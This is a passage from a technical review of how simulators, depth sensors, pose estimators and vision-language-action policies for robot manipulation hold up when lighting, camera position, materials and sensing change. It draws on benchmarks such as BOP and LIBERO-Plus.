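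Engineers reduce such errors through system identification, which means adjusting a simulator's parameters until its robot moves like the real one. Li and colleagues took commands from existing recordings of physical robots and replayed them in the simulator without letting the simulated robot correct its path. They then measured the error

*L* = average distance between gripper positions + average of ½*θ*,

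where *θ* is the angle between the real and simulated orientations of the gripper. The parameters were the stiffness and damping of the joint controllers, which determine how strongly each joint pulls towards its target and how strongly it resists speed. A random search called simulated annealing looked for the values with the lowest error, in three rounds over ever narrower ranges. With the real controller's own values, the simulated gripper missed a can that the real one had picked up. After the search, the same commands produced a successful grasp.

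Li and colleagues then changed the fitted values while keeping the images fixed, which isolated the effect of motor control. As the error *L* rose from 0.131 to 0.267 and then 0.432, a score for how badly the simulator misranked the policies rose from 0.031 to 0.070 and then 0.100.

It is not unusual for a real controller's values to fail in simulation. *Tac2Real* (2026) compared 20 random pairs of simulated and real stiffness values and found that closer values did not reliably produce closer movements. Delays, friction and other unmodelled effects also shape the movement, so *Tac2Real* matched whole trajectories instead. *Dex-X* (2026) calibrated its simulation by moving each arm joint slowly back and forth, and cut the simulated damping of three joints by about 40%, until the lag between the simulated and real arms fell below 10 milliseconds. At the top speed of that movement, a 10-millisecond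 lag puts a gripper half a metre from the joint about 2 millimetres out of position. This is accurate enough for most grasps, but the test was slow and used no load, so it provides little evidence about fast movements or heavy objects.

Abuelsamen found only one result that links a measured error in the simulated dynamics to success on a physical hand. The policy from the most accurate model grasped the object in 8 of 10 attempts, while the policy from the least accurate model never did. X Square Robot cautions that the simulator settings that best reproduce an arm's free movement may not be the best for manipulation. Once the gripper touches an object, its movement also depends on the object's weight and softness and on the force of the impact.

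### Scenes rebuilt from photographs

Matching textures by hand, as in SIMPLER, takes time. Gaussian splatting automates much of the work by building a scene from photographs. It represents the scene as a large number of soft, coloured ellipsoids, each with a position, shape, orientation and opacity, and a colour that can vary with the viewing direction. To produce an image, the software projects the ellipsoids onto the camera's view, sorts them by distance and blends them from front to back. The colour of a pixel is

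*C* = Σᵢ *c*ᵢ *α*ᵢ Πⱼ₍ⱼ<ᵢ₎ (1 − *α*ⱼ),

where *c*ᵢ is the colour of ellipsoid *i* and *α*ᵢ its opacity at that pixel. The product is the share of light that passes through the ellipsoids in front. Training adjusts all these values until the rendered images match the photographs.

*GSWorld* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) used about 300 pictures for each robot and 100 for each object to model them as collections of ellipsoids. A printed marker of known size on the table set the scale, and software aligned the ellipsoids with a standard model of the arm and assigned them to its parts. When the physics engine moves a part of the arm or an object, the matching ellipsoids move with it, and the policy receives a nearly photographic image of the new state.

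A conventional physics engine calculates contact without using the ellipsoids. It relies on collision meshes and material properties that the developers attach separately. Photographs can improve the size and shape of those meshes, but they do not show how heavy a mug is or how easily it slips. Jiang and colleagues weighed their objects, but developers still have to measure or guess friction. Appearance is also only partly corrected, because the ellipsoids' colours include the lighting in the photographs. With this basic method, a shadow on the table stays in place when the mug moves.

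To test whether better images help, Jiang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train some policies on splatted scenes and others on ordinary renderings from the same simulator. On a physical arm, the policies trained on splatted scenes scored 30% at grasping a banana and 20% at moving a spoon, compared with 0% and 5% for the others. Better images helped, although each score comes from ten trials and counts partial success as half. In a separate experiment with four other tasks, policies trained on splatted scenes averaged 75% in simulation and 64% on the robot. Remaining differences in appearance, physics or motor control could all have contributed to this drop.

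### Repeated attempts and precision tasks

X Square Robot tested a policy under several mismatches at once. The company fine-tuned the policy, Wall-OSS-0.5, on demonstrations from a physical two-armed robot, with no simulated data at any stage, and ran it in simulated copies of eight real tasks. The simulated arms followed recorded real movements to within millimetres, and the researchers had matched the lights and objects to the real ones by hand.

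When the task was to put a spoon in a bowl, the policy succeeded in 100% of real trials and 80% of simulated ones. The real robot picked up the spoon on the first try, while the simulated one typically needed about ten tries. Most of the mismatch between simulation and reality doesn't show up in the success rates, which are fairly close, but it is visible in recordings of the gripper's height.

Repeated attempts did not help the robot place a pair of glasses on a wooden shelf. The policy succeeded in 70% of real trials but never in simulation. After a failed placement, the legs of the glasses could fold, leaving them in a state absent from the policy's training data. X Square Robot reports similar failures in the other two precision tasks, sliding a ring onto a rod and stacking cups. A mistake in a precision task can change the scene and make the next attempt harder, whereas a missed spoon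 stays on the table within reach.

Both results come from one policy, and X Square Robot did not determine whether the physics, the controller or the images caused the extra attempts. Simulated and real arm movements matched closely, so a large error in free motion is unlikely, but the calibration did not test what happens when the fingers touch the spoon.

### Reliable and unreliable parts of current simulators

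Simulators are most accurate for the geometry and free movement of the arm. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* notes that careful modelling of the robot can often reduce errors in joint limits, coordinate frames and control rates, while delay, gear play, friction and deformation are harder to remove. Simulators also reproduce simple handling of rigid objects fairly well. Li and colleagues chose tasks with mostly rigid objects because physics engines simulate these best. When they repeated part of their evaluation in NVIDIA's Isaac Sim, which uses a different renderer, the simulated results still agreed well with the real ones.

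Simulation remains weak for soft objects, fingertip grasps and tight fits. It is also hard to tell how much of a particular performance loss comes from contact, because most explanations name a cause without measuring its effect. Abuelsamen found that where researchers have identified a cause, it is usually perception or motor control. In DeXtreme, a project in which a robot hand turns a cube, researchers replayed real movements in a simulator and saw the hand and cube overlap. The overlap occurred because the camera system had misjudged the cube's positions, though readers often blame the contact model.

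A simulator's name no longer identifies its physics engine. By late 2026, Isaac Lab could run on PhysX or on a version of MuJoCo, and the two engines make different errors when simulating contact. Two papers that report results "in Isaac Lab" may therefore describe robots trained with different models of friction.

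## Depth, detection and pose models under changed sensing

Many manipulation systems first run perception models and then use a planner to calculate a grasp from the results, rather than turning an image directly into a movement. For example, a detector draws a box around a mug, a segmentation model marks the mug's pixels, and a depth camera measures the distance at each pixel. A pose model then estimates the mug's six-dimensional pose (three numbers for position and three for orientation). New lighting, another camera or an unfamiliar material can cause errors at any of these steps, and those errors carry into the later ones.

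### How a camera measures depth

A stereo camera has two lenses side by side. Software finds the same point in both images and measures how far it has shifted between them. This shift, the disparity *d*, gives the distance

*Z* = *fB* / *d*,

where *f* is the focal length in pixels and *B* the distance between the lenses. The error grows with the square of the distance. With *f* = 600 pixels and *B* = 5 centimetres, a matching error of a quarter of a pixel changes the result by about 2 millimetres at half a metre and 8 millimetres at one metre. A blank white table has no details to match, so many stereo cameras project infrared dots onto the scene.

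A structured-light camera projects a known pattern of dots or stripes and calculates depth from the way the pattern shifts. The geometry is the same as in a stereo camera, with the projector in place of the second lens. A time-of-flight camera emits infrared light and measures how long it takes to return. One millimetre of depth changes the return time by less than 7 trillionths of a second, so many of these cameras vary the light's brightness in a regular wave and measure how far the returning wave lags behind the emitted one.

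All three methods work best on matt surfaces, which scatter light in every direction. Glass lets most of the light through, and the camera may record the table behind a bottle instead of the bottle. Polished metal can reflect the light away from the sensor, which leaves a hole in the depth map, or reflect another object into view at the wrong distance. Dark surfaces return little light. Sunlight also contains infrared, which can mask the camera's own signal. Time-of-flight cameras tend to overestimate depth in the corners of a bin, because some of the light bounces between the walls before it returns.

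*HTMNet* (2025) lists missing depth and background depth as the two typical errors on transparent and reflective objects. Software can easily detect missing depth, but when a sensor measures the table behind a bottle instead of the bottle, the false reading looks like any other measurement.

A simulator's renderer normally gives the exact distance to the nearest surface, whether it is glass, chrome or cardboard, so a model trained on such depth maps has no examples of a bottle with half its depth readings missing, as can happen with a real sensor. Adding random sensor errors to the simulated data can help. *Bridging the Reality Gap for Pose Estimation Networks using Sensor-Based Domain Randomization* (2020) did this and scored 85.8% on a dataset of household objects, compared with 75.2% for the best earlier method, which had used real training data. The two methods also differed in design,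 so the added sensor errors may explain only part of the gain.

### Transparent objects

Depth errors on glass are hard to measure because a depth camera can't supply the correct depth. *Monocular One-Shot Metric-Depth Alignment for RGB-Based Robot Grasping* (2025) therefore replaced each of its ten transparent test objects with an opaque one of the same shape in the same position and measured that instead. The paper's method, which estimates depth from a colour image, was within about 5% of the correct depth for 73% of pixels when the objects stood on a table, but for only 57% when they lay in a tote. The average error in the tote was 24 millimetres, which the paper describes as good enough for picking objects up with a suction cup.

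Another approach, depth completion, uses the colour image to fill holes in the sensor's depth map and correct false readings. *MIR-Depth* (2026) compared several completion networks on household glassware, using a depth camera on a robot's wrist. With depth maps from three earlier networks, the grasp planner proposed grasps in which the gripper hit the table or missed hollow containers. The paper's new network preserved thin rims and gaps between objects, so the same planner could place the fingers properly. These are individual examples, not success rates.

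Two other completion networks were tested in grasping trials on transparent and reflective objects. *HDCNet* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported increases in grasp success of up to 60%, and *DCIRNet* (2025) reported a 44% improvement for a multi-fingered hand. Gains this large suggest that bad depth had caused many of the earlier failures.

### Training on rendered images

The public BOP (Benchmark for 6D Object Pose Estimation) challenges, which began in 2017 and test only on real images, provide the longest record of how well synthetic training images work. Their main score, average recall, is the share of objects whose estimated pose is close enough to the correct one, averaged over three error measures and a range of tolerances.

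Early pose networks usually trained on "render and paste" images, in which software draws an object and places it on an unrelated photograph. For the 2020 challenge, the organisers supplied 350,000 ray-traced images instead. They dropped the objects into an empty cube with a physics engine and randomised the wall materials, the lights and properties of the objects such as roughness. Hodaň, Sundermeyer and colleagues (2020), in *BOP Challenge 2020 on 6D Object Localization*, then compared training images for CosyPose, the winning method, on the three datasets that include real training photographs:

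| Training images | T-LESS | TUD-L | YCB-V | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ray-traced and real | 72.8 | 82.3 | 82.1 | 79.1 |
| Ray-traced only | 64.0 | 68.5 | 57.4 | 63.3 |
| Render and paste, 1 million images | 45.3 | 42.4 | 25.7 | 37.8 |
| Render and paste, 50,000 images per dataset | 6.1 | 49.5 | 26.5 | 27.4 |

The 50,000 pasted images showed the objects in the same poses as the ray-traced ones, so the 36-point difference in scores comes from lighting, materials and surroundings. Realism mattered most for detecting the object. When the detector trained on ray-traced images and only the pose networks trained on the million pasted ones, the average score was 59.1, about 4 points lower than when both trained on ray-traced images.

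CosyPose still lost almost 16 points when trained without real images. *BOP Challenge 2022 on Detection, Segmentation and Pose Estimation* (2023) reports that the leading method in 2022, GDRNPP, lost about 6 points using colour images alone and 2.5 when it also used depth. GDRNPP was trained on the images rendered for BOP 2020, so better rendering cannot explain the improvement between 2020 and 2022. The improvement more likely came from better networks and stronger random changes to the training images.

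Detectors improved in the same way. Training without real images lowered the score of the 2020 detector by 4.8 points, the best 2022 detector by 3.5 and the best 2023 detector by 2.9, from 79.8 to 76.9 (Hodan, Sundermeyer and colleagues, 2024, *BOP Challenge 2023 on Detection, Segmentation and Pose Estimation*). These scores are averages over seven datasets, but only three have real training images. If the other four scores did not change, the 2023 loss on those three averaged nearly 7 points.

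Industrial parts are harder. In *Lessons and Winning Solutions in Industrial Object Detection and Pose Estimation*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) describe their winning systems from a 2025 bin-picking competition with low-texture parts under difficult lighting. A pose network they trained on synthetic images of the parts scored 0.31 on the competition's accuracy measure. FoundationPose, a general model that needs only a 3D model of each new object, scored 0.58 without any training on the parts. Fine-tuning SAM-6D, another general model, on the competition's synthetic data lowered its average precision from 0.768 to 0.745.

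Huang and colleagues blame the difference between the synthetic and real images. However, FoundationPose also learned from synthetic images, which showed a large and varied collection of objects. A narrow set of unrealistic images is therefore a more likely cause than synthetic training in general.

### Objects absent from training

Models such as FoundationPose save developers from training a new network for every object. Most start with rough guesses at the pose, render the object's 3D model in each guessed pose, compare the result with the camera image and correct the guess. These general models have improved quickly on BOP's seven main datasets:

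| Method | Year | Average recall | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenFlow | 2023 | 67.4 | 34.6 |
| FoundationPose | 2024 | 73.4 | 29.3 |
| Co-op | 2024 | 75.9 | 0.8 |
| FreeZeV2.1 | 2024 | 82.1 | 24.9 |
| WAPR, fast version | 2026 | 80.6 | under 1 |
| WAPR, no time limit | 2026 | 84.5 | no limit |

*BOP Challenge 2024 on Model-Based and Model-Free 6D Object Pose Estimation* (2025) reports the scores up to 2024, and each year shown is the year of entry. The best method trained on the test objects scored 85.6 in 2023, and WAPR nearly matches it on objects it has never trained on.

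Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *WAPR*, trained their model on about two million synthetic images to correct pose guesses that are up to 90 degrees off. This saves time because the model can start from only 12 guesses. They also trained it with imperfect object outlines from a segmentation model, because a robot will not have perfect ones. Performance still depended on the detector, as the fast version scored 80.6 with detections from *MUSE* (2025), which came first in several detection tracks of the 2025 challenge, and 78.1 with another detector's.

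BOP (2025) added three datasets of cluttered industrial parts, recorded with greyscale, multi-view and structured-light cameras. In March 2026, the top methods on BOP's leaderboard for parts seen in training reached an average precision of 0.770 from a single view and 0.841 from several. A second view can reveal a part that glare hides in the first. However, the top multi-view method took more than six minutes per image, and the best method that ran in under a second scored 0.702.

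### Changes in lighting and camera settings

Standard corruption tests began with ImageNet-C, which added noise, blur and similar damage to photographs for image classifiers. *Trustworthy Visual Predicates for Robust Manipulation Understanding under Degradation* (2026) recounts that researchers later made versions for object detectors, including COCO-C and Cityscapes-C, and again found large drops in performance. Those datasets contain everyday photographs and street scenes. *RoboAug* (2026) notes that recent general-purpose detection and segmentation models, including GroundingDINO and SAM3, also often perform worse on robot scenes.

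Huang and colleagues' competition data, which covers four exposure settings and three kinds of lighting, gives indirect evidence of how changed lighting affects a robot's detector. Their detector had an average precision of 0.809 when trained with random lighting changes and 0.768 without them. Two other choices affected precision more. It fell to 0.670 without enlarged image crops, which help with small parts, and to 0.614 when one detector had to distinguish all the parts instead of each part having its own.

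*SenseShift6D* (2025) tested pose models under real changes in lighting and camera settings. GigaPose, a model for unseen objects, had an average recall of 86.4 with the baseline settings. Using the correct answers to choose the best settings raised this to 97.4. Adjusting only the depth sensor gave 92.1, and adjusting only the colour camera gave 93.9. A robot cannot choose settings this way because it does not have the correct answers, but the 11-point difference shows how much a poor exposure or depth setting can reduce the same model's accuracy.

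### From pose error to failed grasp

A gripper that opens to 80 millimetres has 10 millimetres of clearance on each side of a 60-millimetre-wide box when it is centred. If the position estimate is off by 5 millimetres sideways, the fingers still fit around the box and push it towards the centre as they close. With an error of 15 millimetres, one finger hits the top of the box.

Orientation errors also reduce clearance. If the robot grips a long object 10 centimetres from its centre, a 5-degree error moves the gripping point by almost 9 millimetres. Clearance varies between objects. *DexYCB* (2021) found that a large cracker box left less room for pose error than smaller objects, because a slight mistake made the gripper collide with it, while small objects such as scissors were easier to miss.

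*Robotic Task Success Evaluation Under Multi-modal Non-Parametric Object Pose Uncertainty* (2024) turns this reasoning into a probability. The method simulates a grasp with many different pose errors to find the set *A* of errors that it tolerates. The chance of success is then

P(success) = ∫_A *p*(ε) dε,

where *p*(ε) describes how likely the pose model is to make each error ε. For the box, *A* runs from about −10 to +10 millimetres sideways.

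An average error doesn't show how errors are distributed. A model that is always wrong by 5 millimetres has the same average error as one that is wrong by 2.5 millimetres in 80% of cases and by 15 millimetres in the rest, but the second model fails in one case in five.

Benchmark tolerances can hide the same failures. One of BOP's three error measures is the largest distance between a point on the object's surface in the estimated pose and the same point in the correct pose, allowing for symmetry. Hodaň and colleagues chose the largest distance partly because it is a good indicator of whether a grasp will succeed. However, the score averages results over ten tolerances, from 5% to 50% of the object's diameter. If the box is 20 centimetres from corner to corner, the tolerances are 1 to 10 centimetres. A 5-millimetre error passes all ten and a 15-millimetre error passes nine, so this part of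 the score differs by only a tenth, although the grasp succeeds with the smaller error and fails with the larger one.

A detector's box that is 15 millimetres too far left on the same object also counts as correct at the common 50% threshold, because its overlap with the correct box is 60% of their combined area.

*Pose accuracy is not grasp reliability* (Sarowar and Kim, 2026) measured how errors in pose estimates affect grasping in 2,579 scenes, using real images and simulated grasps. FoundationPose passed the usual accuracy test, an average error below 10% of the object's diameter, in 99.7% of scenes. Grasps planned from its estimates succeeded in 79.1% of scenes, compared with 85.6% when the planner had the correct pose. None of the 16 available grasps would have worked in 12.3% of scenes, so 85.6% was close to the maximum possible, 87.7%.

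Sarowar and Kim also added random errors of 5 millimetres along each axis to the correct poses. About 95% of the poses still passed the accuracy test, but grasp success fell to 75.9%. This is consistent with the example of the box, because errors along three axes add up to more than 5 millimetres and grasps near an edge can have very little clearance.

The planner chose better grasps when it allowed for errors in the estimated pose. Sarowar and Kim recorded FoundationPose's errors on training images, used them to generate 16 plausible poses for each new scene, and chose the grasp that worked best across all of them. Success rose to 85.9%, about the same as with the correct pose. In a more cluttered set of scenes, it rose from 68.3% to 75.0%, compared with 78.4% for the correct pose. The method needed about 10 seconds of processor time per scene instead of 0.7. Friction and mass were guesses,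 so the differences between planners are more informative than the success rates.

A robot also cannot pick objects that its detector misses, however accurate its pose estimates are. Huang and colleagues entered two systems in the bin-picking competition. The one based on FoundationPose scored 0.54 for pose accuracy and came third in the final round, which used a physical robot. The other scored 0.31 but came first. Huang and colleagues attribute this to its higher detection rate, which came from combining several camera views, and to the looser accuracy requirements of the physical task. The organisers published only the rankings for the final round, so the difference in grasp success may have been small.

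### Modular systems and end-to-end policies

A modular system keeps perception and planning separate, whereas an end-to-end policy such as OpenVLA maps images to movements in one network. Engineers can test each part of a modular system and often repair it separately. If the camera moves, they can measure its new position and leave the pose model and planner unchanged. However, each part usually passes on a single estimate without its uncertainty, and Sarowar and Kim's results show how many grasps can fail as a result.

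OpenVLA uses only a colour image, so holes in a depth map cannot affect it. It has to infer distance from that image, though, and noise or blur can still cause errors. An end-to-end policy can correct a poor first approach, and so can a modular system that keeps updating its pose estimate from new images, but Sarowar and Kim's planner chose each grasp only once.

In the same study, networks that learned to pick the best of the 16 grasps directly from images succeeded in at most 70.5% of scenes, compared with 79.1% for planning with FoundationPose. The planner had the advantage of a 3D model of each object and a physics simulator. The networks only ranked grasps and did not control an arm, so the comparison is weak evidence about VLAs, but it does suggest that an explicit pose is useful when a good 3D model is available. According to *Benchmarking the Effects of Object Pose Estimation and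 Reconstruction on Robotic Grasping* (2026), even an imperfect model reconstructed from images may be enough. Such models reduced the number of possible grasps, but as long as enough remained, success depended mainly on the accuracy of the pose.

Frontier agents may need separate depth or pose models more than other systems do. For a challenge, the R6D workshop on object pose (2026) tested general vision-language models on finding objects from descriptions such as "the tool for watering plants". The best model had an average precision of 53.7% at drawing a box on the image. The best score for placing a three-dimensional box in the scene from the same single image was 2.6%, by Qwen3-VL. The organisers ran these tests before the workshop in September 2026, and newer models may do better.

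## Changes of texture, lighting, camera and image noise

An end-to-end policy has no separate pose estimate to check after the lighting or camera changes, so researchers measure the effect on the whole task. Many of them use LIBERO-Plus, a simulated benchmark that Fei and colleagues released in October 2025. It alters the 40 tasks of the four standard LIBERO suites in seven ways, divided into 21 components, to produce 10,030 test tasks. Fei and colleagues tested ten openly available policies from 2024 and 2025 that had not been trained on the altered scenes.

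Four of the seven kinds of change affect only the images: background textures, lighting, the external camera and image noise.

### How LIBERO-Plus alters the image

To vary the background, the software applies one of 950 textures to the room, such as brick instead of painted wall, or changes the surface of the table or floor. The lighting changes affect the colour and direction of the light, the strength of highlights on shiny surfaces, and whether the arm and objects cast shadows.

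Camera changes apply only to the fixed external camera. The software may move it back to as much as twice its original distance, swing it around the scene by 15 to 75 degrees, or leave it in place and turn it by 2 to 10 degrees.

The sensor noise category contains motion blur, out-of-focus blur, zoom blur, fog and textured-glass distortion, each at five strengths. The standard deviation of the out-of-focus blur rises from 1 to 10 pixels, so the strongest setting smears each point over 20 pixels or more in a picture about 250 pixels wide. None of the five effects adds the random grain that a real sensor produces in dim light.

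Fei and colleagues generated 14,000 candidate tasks, removed those that all or most of their test policies solved, and balanced the rest. Each remaining task normally runs once. They graded the tasks from level 1 to 5 by how many of four policies solved them, with level 5 for tasks that none solved. A higher level therefore does not necessarily mean a larger camera movement or a stronger blur.

### The 2025 results

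These are percentage success rates on the candidate tasks. OpenVLA-OFT is Kim and colleagues' improved version of OpenVLA, and π0-fast is a version of π0 that outputs compressed action sequences.

| Policy | Unchanged | Camera | Lighting | Background | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 19.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 |
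| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 75.8 |

OpenVLA-OFT lost 37.4 points when the camera moved but only 4.7 when the background changed. The original OpenVLA failed almost completely under new lighting as well. π0-fast lost 10 to 19 points under each of the four changes, so the kind of change mattered much less for it.

The paper's abstract describes performance dropping "from 95% to below 30% under modest perturbations". Six of the ten policies start at 94% or higher. With a moved camera, three of these six fall below 30% (π0, OpenVLA-OFT without its wrist camera, and UniVLA, which scores 4.3%), while the other three stay close to 60%. All ten policies average 28% with a moved camera, but none scores near that average, since four score between 57% and 67% and six score 17% or lower. Across all seven kinds of change, the average is 52%. The abstract's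 figures therefore hold for some policies under the most harmful changes, but they don't describe the typical loss. "Modest" also understates a camera move of up to 75 degrees around the table.

### Stray text in the instructions

Some of the apparent loss on LIBERO-Plus comes from altered instructions rather than altered images. The benchmark records the details of each change in the task's file name, and its software appends part of that name to the instruction. The policy receives a normal instruction followed by something like "table 1". *SimpleMemVLA* (2026) notes that this happens with every kind of change except reworded instructions, so a test with a moved camera also changes the text.

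Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *HOMEWARD*, ran the 1,599 camera tasks with and without the extra text:

| Policy | With extra text | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 14.8 | 68.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 58.2 | 62.5 |
| π0.5 | 69.4 | 76.5 |

About two thirds of π0's apparent loss to camera movement came from the instruction text. The text had a much smaller effect on the other two policies. The original OpenVLA succeeded in only 3.6% of the camera tasks even with normal instructions, so the text does not explain its failure. Lyu and colleagues did not run this test on UniVLA or the version of OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera, and the text may have contributed to their low scores too.

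Later papers differ in how they handle the extra text in the instructions. *ELMO* (2026), for example, removes it, while *SimpleMemVLA* follows the official procedure and leaves it in. A difference of several points between two papers' results may therefore come from the instructions.

### What the wrist camera contributes

Removing the wrist camera from OpenVLA-OFT made almost no difference to its success rate in unchanged scenes or with new backgrounds, but lowered it by 43 points when the external camera moved, by 25 under noise and by 18 under new lighting. The versions with and without the wrist camera were fine-tuned separately, which may account for part of the difference.

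LIBERO-Plus moves only the external camera in its camera test. This favours policies that also use a wrist camera, because one of their views still comes from a familiar position. Their scores don't measure how well they work if someone knocks the wrist camera or mounts it differently.

Fei and colleagues tested how well policies work with the wrist view alone by replacing camera images with black frames. Success fell to nearly zero when they blacked out every camera, but three policies still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of rollouts when they blacked out only the external one. They conclude that the wrist camera provides close-range information about shape and contact that changes little with the lighting. Consistent with this explanation, OpenVLA, NORA and WorldVLA, which have only an external camera, lost between 50 and 72 points under new lighting.

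The black-frame test shows that the wrist view is often sufficient in LIBERO, but it doesn't measure how much a policy relies on that view when both cameras work. A black frame is far outside the training distribution and may disrupt the policy. LIBERO also makes the task easier for a robot with only a wrist view, because objects start within a few centimetres of their usual positions. The arm can begin with a familiar movement, and the object will probably come into view. If a mug started 20 centimetres from its usual spot, it might never come into the wrist camera's view.

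### Why moving the camera does more harm

Moving the camera changes which movement goes with which position in the image, whereas new textures and lighting do not.

*Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Tsagkas, Sochopoulos et al., 2026) tests w²VLA, a policy that receives a map of where the relevant objects are in the image. For the LIBERO tests, the simulator supplied a perfect map. Success fell by only 1.6 points under new lighting, 1.1 with new backgrounds and 0.5 under noise. Moving the camera reduced it from 88.6% to 9.8%. The map still marked the right objects, but the policy had learned to convert image positions into movements for only one camera position.

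Lyu and colleagues found that, after the camera was moved, the first planned movement was still within 1 to 4 degrees of the right direction, but its length was wrong by 17% to 28%. A planned movement of 10 centimetres would end about 2 or 3 centimetres from where it should.

Using the simulator's exact depth to redraw each image as the original camera would have seen it reduced the error in length to between 3% and 10%. OpenVLA-OFT's success rose from 79.7% to 90.4% on the camera tasks in LIBERO-Goal, and from 35.3% to 76.1% on those in LIBERO-Long. Correcting the image could therefore recover most of the loss on these tasks without changing the policy. Warping the image as if the scene were flat instead lowered success on LIBERO-Goal to 70.8%. When a camera moves, near and far objects shift by different amounts in the image, and a flat warp cannot reproduce that.

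A robot outside a simulator does not have exact depth, so HOMEWARD, the paper's method, estimates it with a pretrained network. That network tends to break the thin, moving arm into fragments in its depth estimates, so HOMEWARD draws the arm separately, using the robot's joint readings. Across all the camera tasks, HOMEWARD raised the success rate from 62.5% to 77.6% for OpenVLA-OFT and from 76.5% to 95.1% for π0.5, without any training. It needs a reference picture from the original camera and a record of that camera's position, and it has been tested only in simulation.

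### Larger changes and stronger blur

Unlike the LIBERO-Plus levels, other tests directly measure the size of a change. Lyu and colleagues moved the camera around the workspace by small, medium and large amounts, up to 60 degrees sideways and 15 centimetres nearer or farther. Each number below is the success rate over 500 rollouts of LIBERO-Long tasks.

| Policy | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
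| OpenVLA-OFT | 80.6 | 9.6 | 11.0 |
| π0.5 | 86.4 | 55.6 | 9.0 |
| π0 | 66.0 | 16.6 | 5.4 |

π0.5 tolerated a medium shift much better than the other two, but all three almost always failed after a large one. These rollouts used reworded instructions, which may have lowered all the scores somewhat. LIBERO-Long is also a demanding test, since its tasks leave more time for errors to accumulate. On the LIBERO-Plus camera tasks, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 91.8% of those based on LIBERO-Spatial and 35.3% of those based on LIBERO-Long. Length is not the whole explanation, because it also managed only 45.7% on the shorter LIBERO-Object tasks.

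*LIBERO-MOR* (2026) tested several changes at three strengths on GR00T-N1.7, a VLA from NVIDIA:

| Change | Mild | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 63.0 | 46.0 | 29.0 |
| Camera shake | 66.0 | 64.0 | 31.5 |
| Out-of-focus blur | 67.0 | 64.0 | 47.0 |
| Brightness | 62.0 | 66.5 | 61.0 |
| Image compression | 61.5 | 67.0 | 65.0 |

Success fell steadily as the camera moved farther. Shake and blur had little additional effect until they became strong, and stronger changes in brightness or compression did not consistently reduce success.

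An average over all noise tasks can hide such differences. The policy in *SimpleMemVLA* scored 74.2% on the noise category of LIBERO-Plus. Its failures were concentrated in three of the five kinds of noise, where success was 60–70% overall and 39–47% at the highest strength. The average is therefore a poor guide for a developer who expects one particular condition, such as a slightly dirty lens or heavy motion blur.

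### Scores in late 2026

Many newer policies lose very little when the lighting in LIBERO-Plus changes. Tsagkas and colleagues list results for π0.5 from an earlier paper by Han and colleagues. The model's success rate was 96.9% in unchanged scenes and fell by 0.8 percentage points under new lighting, 1.7 with new backgrounds, 10.2 under noise and 24.9 with a moved camera.

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) retested π0.5 in *GenPA*, along with five other released policies and their own, GenPA. They removed the stray text from the instructions, and their results for π0.5 are within about 3 points of the earlier ones. All the scores for unchanged scenes except GenPA's come from published reports. The total covers all seven kinds of change.

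| Policy | Unchanged | Camera | Lighting | Background | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.8 | 64.7 | 95.4 | 89.6 | 76.8 | 71.8 |
| π0.5 | 96.9 | 72.2 | 96.7 | 96.5 | 89.8 | 85.9 |
| VLANeXt | 97.4 | 89.5 | 95.1 | 89.2 | 95.6 | 83.6 |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5 | 80.2 | 99.1 | 88.9 | 95.1 | 85.6 |
| Fast-WAM | 97.6 | 46.4 | 97.1 | 66.9 | 69.5 | 70.2 |
| ImageWAM | 98.4 | 79.4 | 97.6 | 88.5 | 95.2 | 82.1 |
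| GenPA | 99.1 | 81.8 | 98.0 | 82.4 | 92.9 | 83.8 |

Cosmos Policy and Fast-WAM are built on networks that generate video, and ImageWAM and GenPA on networks that generate images. All seven policies succeed in at least 95% of the lighting tasks. Their scores range from 46% to 89% when the camera is moved, and Fast-WAM also loses about 30 points when the background changes. These losses don't show in the scores for unchanged scenes, where Fast-WAM does slightly better than π0.5.

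*IndustrialVLA-Bench* found a similar pattern in its six models, which averaged 95.4% under new lighting and 58.3% with a moved camera. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 scored highest in unchanged scenes but lowest with a moved camera, at 40.2%. ABot-M0, the policy tested in *RoboSeed*, scored 94.9% under new lighting and 65.7% with a moved camera.

Good results under new lighting are common in late 2026, but there are exceptions, so a developer still has to check each policy. The policy in *Leap-VLA* (2026) succeeded in only 53.5% of tasks with new lighting and 55.6% with new backgrounds, compared with 77.2% with a moved camera and 82.6% with noise. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports an overall success rate of 87.8%, among the highest, and 86.8% under new lighting, but only 60.9% with a moved camera.

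*E0.5* (2026) reports a total score of 88.8%, which appears to be the highest for a policy that did not train on the benchmark's changes. The policy is built on a network pretrained to reconstruct three-dimensional scenes and learns to predict depth and camera position along with its actions. It scored 98.5% under new lighting and 84.4% with a moved camera. VLANeXt, which is built on an ordinary vision-language network, scored higher with a moved camera (89.5%), though knowledge of geometry may still help there.

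Training on examples of the changes can raise the overall success rate further. *ZimaBlue* (2026) reports 86.7% without the LIBERO-Plus training set and 92.0% with it. Success with a moved camera rose from 58.1% to 95.4%. Because the training set includes similar camera movements, the higher score is weaker evidence of how the model would handle changes nobody anticipated.

*Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot* (2026) reports a 95.8% success rate for an agent that is first given a video of the task in the original scene. This rate was measured on 120 tasks instead of 10,030, so its 95% confidence interval is roughly 91% to 98%. Under new lighting, the video raised success from 76.5% to 94.1%, a difference of about three rollouts.

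Small differences between the leading policies mean little even on the full benchmark, because its 10,030 tasks are variations on only 40. When Lyu and colleagues accounted for this, the 95% confidence interval for OpenVLA-OFT's 15.1-point gain on the camera tasks ran from 7.6 to 22.9 points.

Tang and colleagues also tested a version of their language model trained only on LIBERO. Its score fell by between 7 and 15 points in each suite on LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-PRO. In LIBERO-Plus, changing the starting pose lowered this model's score more than any change to the image did.

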